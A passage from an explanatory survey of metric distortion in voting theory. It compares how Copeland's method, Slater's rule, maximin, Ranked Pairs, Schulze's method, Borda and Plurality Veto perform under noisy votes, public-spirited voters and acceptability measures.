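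Both papers connect these results with AI. Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Gölz and colleagues show that the most common training method favours the Borda winner when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, and that a newer method corresponds to maximal lotteries.

### How far to trust the noise

The model assumes that voters with little at stake vote almost at random, which isn't always true. A homeowner may care only slightly about taller buildings and still know exactly how to vote. If all homeowners are like this, the majority rejects the proposal and the ratio is 11 again.

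β also depends on the range of utilities. Only the product of β and the utility gap matters, so β measures the largest possible stake relative to the size of the errors. If homeowners vote for their preferred outcome 73% of the time, then β is 100 on a scale where renters have utility 1, and rejection wins by about 66 to 34. So the guarantee is weakest when a few people have far more at stake than everyone else, which is when it would be most useful.

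All these results are also limits for very large electorates. When β is 1 and everybody gets 0.1 more from a than from b, a can expect only 52.5% of the vote. It takes about 1,600 voters for that lead to reach twice its standard error. The bounds are good at low values of β because the errors of many voters cancel out, which may not happen in a committee of nine.

Another weakness, which Alipour and Goyal point out, is that voters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion measures a ratio. If a\* is worth 0.01 to everyone and w is worth 0.001, the ratio is 10, but w still gets 49% of the vote on average when β = 4. With 101 voters, w would beat a\* about 43% of the time.

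### Distances with noisy votes

In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) avoid this mismatch by making errors depend on the ratio of two distances. A voter at distance d(a) from a and d(b) from b ranks a above b with probability

$$\frac{d(b)^\theta}{d(a)^\theta+d(b)^\theta},$$

where a higher θ means fewer errors. With θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from b as from a ranks a higher four times out of five.

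For θ = 2 and a large electorate, the social cost of Copeland's winner is provably at most twice the optimum, compared with five times without noise. A candidate who beats another by majority has at most √2 times the other's social cost, so a chain of two such wins gives a factor of at most 2. The proof relies on Copeland's winner being uncovered, meaning that it can reach every other candidate through at most two majority wins. Slater's winner is also uncovered, so the same bound should hold for it.

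In the clinic example, the people at a\* live equally far from w and z, and they all ranked w higher on the earlier ballots. With noise, they split evenly between the two. The villagers, who live three times as far from w as from z, rank w above z only a tenth of the time. In a large electorate with the same proportions, z therefore beats w by about 70 to 30. Since a\* beats both w and z, both rules choose it, and it is the best place for the clinic.

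More noise doesn't always lower the bound, which is about 2.1 for θ = 1.2, 2.0 for θ = 2 and 3.4 for θ = 4. As θ grows further and votes become more accurate, the bound approaches 9. The correct figure without noise is 5, so the bound is too high for accurate voters. Goyal and Sarmasarkar leave closing this gap to future work.

### Average ballots and average utilities

Noise changes the ballots, but the bounds still describe the worst electorate. Frank and Lederer instead draw the ballots at random and ask how bad the outcome could be for each set, over all distances that fit it. In the simplest model, impartial culture, every voter is equally likely to submit any ranking. With m alternatives and many voters, the average of these worst ratios tends to

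$$2+\frac{1}{m-1}$$

for every deterministic rule with a finite metric distortion. This includes both Copeland's method and Slater's rule, since neither ever exceeds 5. The limit is 2.25 with five alternatives and 2.07 with fifteen. It is the same for all these rules because every ranking becomes about equally common, and the ballots then give almost no reason to prefer one alternative to another.

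The simulations compared five lotteries, using 14 ways of generating ballots, with 5, 10 or 15 alternatives and between 11 and 201 voters. Each combination was tested on 1,000 elections. The average ratio was usually between 2 and 2.5. Maximal lotteries based only on the majority graph did almost exactly as well as those based on margins, although the worst-case ratio is 4 for the majority graph and 3 for margins.

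Frank and Lederer did not run Copeland's method or Slater's rule in these simulations. The majority-graph lotteries are the closest substitute, because they are also Condorcet-consistent. The results therefore give a fair idea of how the two rules perform in elections without cycles, but not of how either performs when a cycle occurs, or which does better.

A test on real data gave similar results. For each day of 2017, Frank and Lederer treated countries as voters and their most-played songs on Spotify as alternatives. A typical day had 40 to 50 countries and about 20 songs. In the first three months, one song was often so dominant that four of the five lotteries had very low ratios. The exception was the lottery that elects a randomly chosen voter's favourite.

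Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, average over utilities instead. They fix the rankings, draw each utility independently from one distribution, and sort each voter's draws to match that voter's ranking. They also invert the ratio, so that 1 is the best possible score. With two alternatives, Copeland's method and Slater's rule are both equivalent to majority rule, which maximises both the expected score and the expected welfare for every distribution.

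With more alternatives, the rule with the highest expected welfare gives points for each place in a ranking, equal to the expected utility of an alternative in that place. The right points depend on the distribution, and this can completely change the verdict on a Condorcet winner. Take the four-alternative election again, with c in second place on every ballot:

- If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four places are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on average. Then c has an expected welfare of 1.8 and a has 1.6, so c is the best choice.
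- If each alternative is worth 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, a first place is worth about 0.039 and a second place only 0.0006. Electing c then gives about 22 times less expected welfare than electing a.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no rule can come within a fixed factor of the highest expected welfare for every distribution. Their results for more than two alternatives are mostly about rules that give points for places, and don't cover Copeland's method or Slater's rule. But the loss can be bounded when utilities are evenly spread. A Condorcet winner then has an expected utility of more than ½ per voter, because it stands above more than half of its rivals on the average ballot. No alternative can have more than 1, so the best expected welfare is less than twice the Condorcet winner's. In a cycle without pairwise ties, the winner under either rule still beats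 at least half of its rivals. It therefore stands above more than a quarter of them on the average ballot, so the best expected welfare is less than four times the winner's.

These limits allow for the worst possible ballots. If the ballots are random too, the loss nearly disappears. With 1,001 voters and independent, evenly spread utilities, each alternative has a social welfare of about 500, give or take 9, so even the worst choice loses only a few per cent. But this is weak evidence for any rule, because it assumes that alternatives differ only by chance. Gonczarowski and colleagues consider this kind of independence their model's main limitation, since in reality some alternatives are stronger than others, and a voter who likes one Republican candidate will probably like another.

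### How often do majorities form a cycle?

Under impartial culture with three alternatives and three voters, 12 of the 216 possible sets of ballots produce a cycle, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the share approaches

$$1-3\left(\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\right)\approx 8.8\%.$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a given alternative beats both others. It is more than ¼ because a ballot that ranks an alternative above one rival is more likely than not to rank it above the other. With four alternatives, the chance of no Condorcet winner rises to about 17.5%.

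Real electorates probably have fewer cycles, because voters' preferences have more in common. In the extreme case, if voters and alternatives all lie on one left-right line and voters rank by distance without errors, the alternative closest to the middle voter wins every pairwise vote. This is because everyone on one side of that voter agrees with them about any given pair. Noise doesn't create cycles in a large electorate if all voters have the same utilities, because the better of two alternatives always gets more than half of the expected vote. It can when voters' utilities differ, and Goyal and Sarmasarkar cite Hinich's 1977 result that the median voter theorem fails when voting is probabilistic.

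Gonczarowski and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, *The Impartial Culture Maximizes the Probability of Majority Cycles*. The title's claim can't be true of every possible model, since a large electorate that splits evenly between abc, bca and cab almost always has a cycle. But the claim supports treating 8.8% as a high estimate for ordinary elections with three alternatives. None of these calculations measures how often cycles occur in real elections, so they can't show how much the choice between Copeland's method and Slater's rule matters in practice.

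## Would counting the size of majorities reduce the loss?

Rules that count the size of majorities can avoid some of the worst choices that Copeland's method and Slater's rule make in a cycle, but they don't always have a better worst case. With public-spirited voters, whether they do depends on the number of alternatives. If rankings reflect distances, the best rule of this kind found so far reduces the worst ratio from 5 to about 3.83.

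### Four rules that respect the landslide

In the 100-voter election with three duplicates, both rules elect w although a\* beats it by 98 to 2. Four well-known rules use the margins in different ways:

- Maximin elects the alternative whose heaviest defeat is the lightest.
- Kemeny's rule works like Slater's rule, but each reversed arrow costs its margin instead of 1.
- Ranked Pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The winner is the alternative with no kept defeat.
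- Schulze's method rates a chain of majorities by its weakest link. It elects an alternative whose best chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's best chain back.

Under maximin, a\* wins outright because at most 51 voters prefer any one rival to it. The corresponding maximum is 98 for w and 66 or 67 for each duplicate.

Kemeny's rule minimizes the total margin of the majorities that a ranking reverses. Placing w above a\* adds at least 96 to that total, the margin of the landslide. Placing a\* directly above w adds only 6, because it reverses one majority with a margin of 2 for each duplicate. (Every ranking also has to break the cycle among the duplicates.) The rule ties a\* with the duplicate d1. Ranked Pairs locks in the landslide first, so w can't win, and the winner is a\* or d1 depending on the order in which the 51 to 49 majorities are processed. Schulze's method also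 ties a\* with d1.

Electing d1 gives a welfare ratio of 2.9, compared with 6.6 for w. One more a\* supporter would make all four rules elect a\*, while Copeland's method and Slater's rule would still elect w.

Kemeny's rule is less safe than this suggests, because it adds up the margins of the majorities it reverses. With more than 48 duplicates, reversing one majority with a margin of 96 gives a smaller total than reversing one small majority for each duplicate, so the rule elects w. We can make the two large groups as big as we like and add enough duplicates to match. So when the number of alternatives is unlimited, Kemeny's distortion is at least (2/γ − 1)², the same figure as for Copeland's method. Extra duplicates don't help w under Ranked Pairs, which keeps the large majority however many small ones conflict with it.

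All four rules are Condorcet-consistent, so they can improve on Copeland's method and Slater's rule only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Maximin is better with few alternatives and worse with many

Some alternative has at least 1/m of the first places, so at most (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer any rival to it. The maximin winner's heaviest defeat is no worse than this, so at least 1/m of the voters prefer it to a\*. Applying the key lemma for public-spirited voters with s = 1/m gives the upper bound in

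$$\frac{(m-1)(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+1\;\le\;\operatorname{dist}(\text{maximin})\;\le\;\frac{m(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+1.$$

Flanigan and colleagues prove both bounds, the lower one for voters who all have the same γ.

With z = (1 − γ)/γ, Copeland's distortion is (2z + 1)² = 4z² + 4z + 1, and maximin's is at most mz + 1. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by z leaves 4z + 4 = 4/γ for Copeland and m for maximin, so maximin has the better guarantee when m is below 4/γ. Maximin has the worse guarantee when m is above 4/γ + 1, by the same calculation with its lower bound.

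| Public spirit γ | Maximin, 5 alternatives | Maximin, 20 alternatives | Maximin, 100 alternatives | Copeland and Slater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 to 46 | 172 to 181 | 892 to 901 | 361 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 6 | 20 to 21 | 100 to 101 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 2 to 2.25 | 5.75 to 6 | 25.75 to 26 | 2.25 |

With five candidates, maximin has the better guarantee whenever γ is below 0.8. With γ = 0.1, it keeps this advantage up to 39 candidates. So for an ordinary election with few candidates and fairly selfish voters, using the margins gives a much better bound, although a ratio of 46 is still very bad.

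Maximin does badly with many alternatives because an alternative's score depends only on its heaviest defeat, not on how many defeats it has. An example of the kind that Flanigan and colleagues use has 1,000 voters, γ = 0.5 and eleven alternatives. Ten of them, c1 to c10, are arranged in a circle. Each voter ranks these ten in order around the circle, and 100 voters start from each one. The eleventh, w, is at the top of 101 ballots and at the bottom of the other 899.

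Each of the ten alternatives in the circle loses to its predecessor by 900 to 100. Maximin elects w because its worst defeat is slightly smaller: it loses to each of the ten by 899 to 101. Suppose the 899 voters have utility 1 for each of the ten and 0 for w, while the other 101 have utility 0.82 for w and 0 for the rest. Then each of the ten gives about 10.9 times as much welfare as w. Copeland's method and Slater's rule never elect an alternative that loses every pairwise vote, so they would elect one of the ten and lose no welfare in this example.

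#### Ranked Pairs and Schulze under public spirit

The upper bound for maximin also applies to Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method. Kempe (2019) explains in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* that under both rules, if a\* beats the winner w, a chain of majorities leads from w back to a\*, each at least as large as the majority for a\* over w.

Together these majorities form a cycle. If the cycle has k alternatives, a voter's ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of its k arrows. The smallest majority in the cycle therefore contains at most (k − 1)/k of the voters, and so does the majority for a\* over w. This means at least 1/k of the voters, and so at least 1/m, prefer w to a\*. The key lemma then gives the same upper bound as for maximin. A winner under either rule can lose 98 to 2 to another alternative only in a cycle of at least 50 alternatives.

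Under public spirit, no deterministic rule can improve much on the better of maximin and Copeland's method. Bedaywi and colleagues' lower bound for all deterministic rules implies that maximin's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when m is below 4/γ, and that Copeland's is when m is larger. Someone who knew γ could choose between the two rules accordingly, but nobody is likely to know it precisely.

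### Borda, plurality and other scoring rules

Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that Copeland's method and the Borda rule are closely linked. Copeland's method counts the pairwise contests an alternative wins, while Borda counts the votes it receives in all its pairwise contests. In the 100-voter election, a\* receives 245 votes, each duplicate about 200 and w 155, so Borda elects a\*.

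With public-spirited voters, however, Borda's distortion also grows with m. Flanigan and colleagues prove the same two bounds for Borda as for maximin. Suppose there are ten alternatives, 11% of voters rank w first and a\* last, and everyone else ranks a\* first and w second. Borda elects w, because the 11% put eight alternatives between w and a\* while the others put none. With γ = 0.5, a\* can have about ten times the welfare of w. Every Condorcet-consistent rule elects a\*, because 89% of voters rank it first.

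Plurality's distortion is exactly m(1 − γ)/γ + 1. Veto, which elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last, has no finite bound on its distortion, even with public spirit.

Plurality, Borda and veto are all positional scoring rules, which give points for each place in a ranking. Flanigan and colleagues prove that every such rule has distortion at least of order √m if γ is fixed below 1. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0. Then two neighbouring places among roughly the first √m must differ in value by at most about 1/√m. Let most voters put a\* and w in these two places, with a\* higher. A fraction of voters of order 1/√m can then make w the winner by ranking it first and a\* last. Since so few voters prefer w to a\*, w may have very little welfare.

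Flanigan and colleagues also design a scoring rule, Piecewise, whose distortion grows no faster than m^(2/3). Its points fall steadily over the first m^(2/3) places and are zero after that. But for a fixed γ, every positional scoring rule has a worse guarantee than Copeland's method once m is large enough.

### Ranked Pairs can do worse than Copeland with distances

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Ranked Pairs has a metric distortion of 3, the lowest possible for a deterministic rule, in elections with up to four alternatives. They conjectured that the same holds for any number of alternatives, but Goel and colleagues showed that Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method can both reach 5 in larger elections. In the clinic example, Ranked Pairs elects a\* or z, with a ratio of 1 or 2.9, while Copeland's method may elect w, with a ratio of 4.8.

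Kempe then proved that both rules' distortion grows in proportion to √m. For large m, it lies between about 0.7√m and 2.8√m. With 200 alternatives, even the lower bound is about 10, twice Copeland's distortion of 5.

The upper bound uses the chain of majorities from w back to a\*. Suppose there are 200 alternatives. If at least 5% of voters prefer w to a\*, the direct comparison limits the ratio to 2/0.05 − 1 = 39. Otherwise, a\* beats w with more than 95% of the vote, and each alternative in the chain beats the next with more than 95%. Over ten consecutive links, at most 10 × 5% = 50% of voters disagree with one or more of the links, so at least half prefer the alternative at the start to the one at the end. A chain of up to 199 links can therefore be replaced by at most 20 ordinary majority steps. Each step adds 2 to the bound, which gives 1 + 2 × 20 = 41.

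Copeland's winner reaches a\* in at most two steps. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method guarantee strong links but allow long chains, and with many alternatives the length of the chain can matter more than the strength of its links. These results don't show that either rule is worse than Copeland's method for the handful of candidates in most elections.

### Rules designed to use the margins

Munagala and Wang got below 5 with a rule based on the weighted uncovered set. Charikar and colleagues show that a small change to Copeland's method finds a member of this set. The changed method counts only defeats in which the opponent gets more than 61.8% of the vote, and elects the alternative with the fewest such defeats. In the 100-voter election, a\* has no such defeat, while w and the duplicates each have one, so a\* wins.

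Let t be the threshold, so that x beats y heavily when more than a fraction t of the voters prefer x to y. If a\* doesn't beat w heavily, at least 1 − t of the voters prefer w to a\*, and the ratio is at most 2/(1 − t) − 1. If a\* does beat w heavily, some z must beat a\* heavily without beating w heavily, because w has no more heavy defeats than a\*. At least 1 − t of the voters then prefer w to z, and more than t prefer z to a\*, so Kempe's general bound for chains limits the ratio to the larger of 2/(1 − t) − 1 and 1 + 2/t.

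At t = 0.5, these expressions equal 3 and 5, and the larger is Copeland's figure. Raising the threshold increases the first and lowers the second until both equal 2 + √5, or about 4.24, at t ≈ 0.618. This improves the worst case in cycles, but the rule may then elect the loser of a 61 to 39 vote between two alternatives. Breaking ties in favour of the Condorcet winner would prevent that without raising the bound.

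Charikar and colleagues lower the bound to 3.9312 with a rule called Unblanketed Set. The rule tests each alternative w against every possible a\*. In each test, it may compare w with any k that is either a\* itself or an alternative that at least 68% of voters prefer to a\*. The alternative w passes if at most 53% of voters prefer k to w. It also passes if at most 68% prefer k to w and there is another alternative x such that at least 53% prefer w to x and at most 53% prefer k to x. Some alternative always passes every test, and the rule elects one that does.

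The newest version, from August 2026, lowers the bound to 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) connects w with the stand-in through a longer chain of comparisons. Each step would normally add to the loss. Here each comparison may fail to favour w by a factor of up to √2, but every case in the proof needs only one comparison, so the factor enters the bound once, however long the chain is. With five or six alternatives, a version of the rule guarantees a bound of 3.33.

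#### What pairwise totals cannot show

No deterministic rule that uses only the pairwise vote totals can guarantee a winner whose total distance from the voters is at most 3 times that of the best alternative. Charikar and colleagues prove this using five alternatives in a cycle, with majorities of about 61%, 64%, 68%, 72% and 76%. For each alternative, they construct ballots and distances that produce exactly these vote totals but make its total distance at least 3.1128 times that of the best alternative.

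This extends the exchange of roles that gave the lower bound of 5 for majority-graph rules, but the majorities must now be unequal. Munagala and Wang proved that if the totals are the same from every position in a cycle, every alternative is within a factor of 3 of the optimum. Lin and Wang raised the lower bound to 3.1828 with 17 alternatives.

The table gives the best possible metric distortion for each kind of information, or the range in which it must lie.

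| What the rule uses | Electing one winner outright | Drawing the winner by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Majority graph | 5 | 4 |
| Pairwise vote totals | 3.18 to 3.83 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.113 to 2.125 |

These improvements apply to the total distance. No deterministic rule can improve on Copeland's guarantee for the median distance, and Munagala and Wang show that their rule doesn't improve the fairness ratio. With noisy votes, the lower bound of about 5β/8 for rules with rounded margins is low enough that such a rule could still improve on Copeland's method.

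### Full rankings reach three

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* settled the question for full rankings in 2020. Its rule, Plurality Matching, elects an alternative w for which we can assign each voter i a different partner j so that i likes w at least as much as j's first choice, t. (A voter may be their own partner.) The hard part of the proof is to show that such an alternative always exists. The factor of 3 then follows quickly:

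$$d(i,w)\le d(i,t)\le d(i,a^*)+d(j,a^*)+d(j,t)\le d(i,a^*)+2\,d(j,a^*).$$

The middle step uses the triangle inequality, and the last step holds because j is at least as close to t as to a\*. When we sum over all voters, each appears once as i and once as j, so the social cost of w is at most three times that of a\*.

In 2022, Kizilkaya and Kempe found Plurality Veto, a much simpler rule with the same guarantee. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) presents it as a remedy for the shortcomings of Plurality Matching. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing one point each from their least favourite alternative that still has points. There are as many points as voters, and the alternative that loses the last point wins.

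*Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) explains how this process produces the required partners. The winner still has a point at every turn, so each voter likes the winner at least as much as the alternative they veto. Each vetoed point came from a voter who ranked that alternative first, and that voter becomes the vetoing voter's partner.

In the clinic example, w starts with two points and the first two villagers to vote remove both, so w can't win in any order of voting. The winner is a\* or z, depending on the order.

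Plurality Veto requires each voter's ranking of the remaining alternatives, which pairwise totals don't show. Charikar and colleagues also study rules that use more information than pairwise totals but less than each voter's full ranking. With counts of how often each alternative is the favourite and the least favourite within every group of k alternatives, a rule can achieve a distortion that approaches 3 as k grows.

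### How many voters find the winner acceptable

The case for margins is stronger if a good winner is one that many voters can accept. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, assume that each voter accepts every alternative within some distance. The loss, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of voters who accept the most widely accepted alternative minus the share who accept the winner. They use a difference because, with a ratio, it is easy to construct elections in which any rule has an infinite loss.

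Suppose everyone in the clinic example accepts a site within 1 km. All 100 voters accept a\*, 51 accept z and 2 accept w. If Copeland's method elects w, the loss is 0.98. Ranked Pairs elects a\* or z, so its loss is at most 0.49.

Copeland's loss can come arbitrarily close to 1 when there is no Condorcet winner. For Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, the maximum loss is (ℓ − 1)/ℓ, where ℓ is the size of the Smith set, the smallest group of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside it. With three alternatives in a cycle, this is 2/3. Pierczyński and Skowron prove that no rule based on rankings has a lower maximum loss for any given ℓ. If there is a Condorcet winner, every Condorcet-consistent rule, including Copeland's method, has a loss of at most 1/2.

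The difference follows from the earlier argument about cycles. Any voter who accepts a\* but not w must prefer a\* to w, so the loss can't exceed the share of voters with that preference. Under Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, this share is at most (k − 1)/k when the cycle contains k alternatives, and k can't exceed ℓ. Copeland's method has no such limit, because its winner can lose to a\* by any margin.

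Pierczyński and Skowron recommend Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method because they do well on both total distance and acceptability. They relied on a distance figure of 5 for both rules, which Kempe's result has since superseded. The recommendation is still reasonable when there are few candidates, but with hundreds of them, Copeland's method has a better guarantee than either rule for total distance, though a worse one for acceptability.
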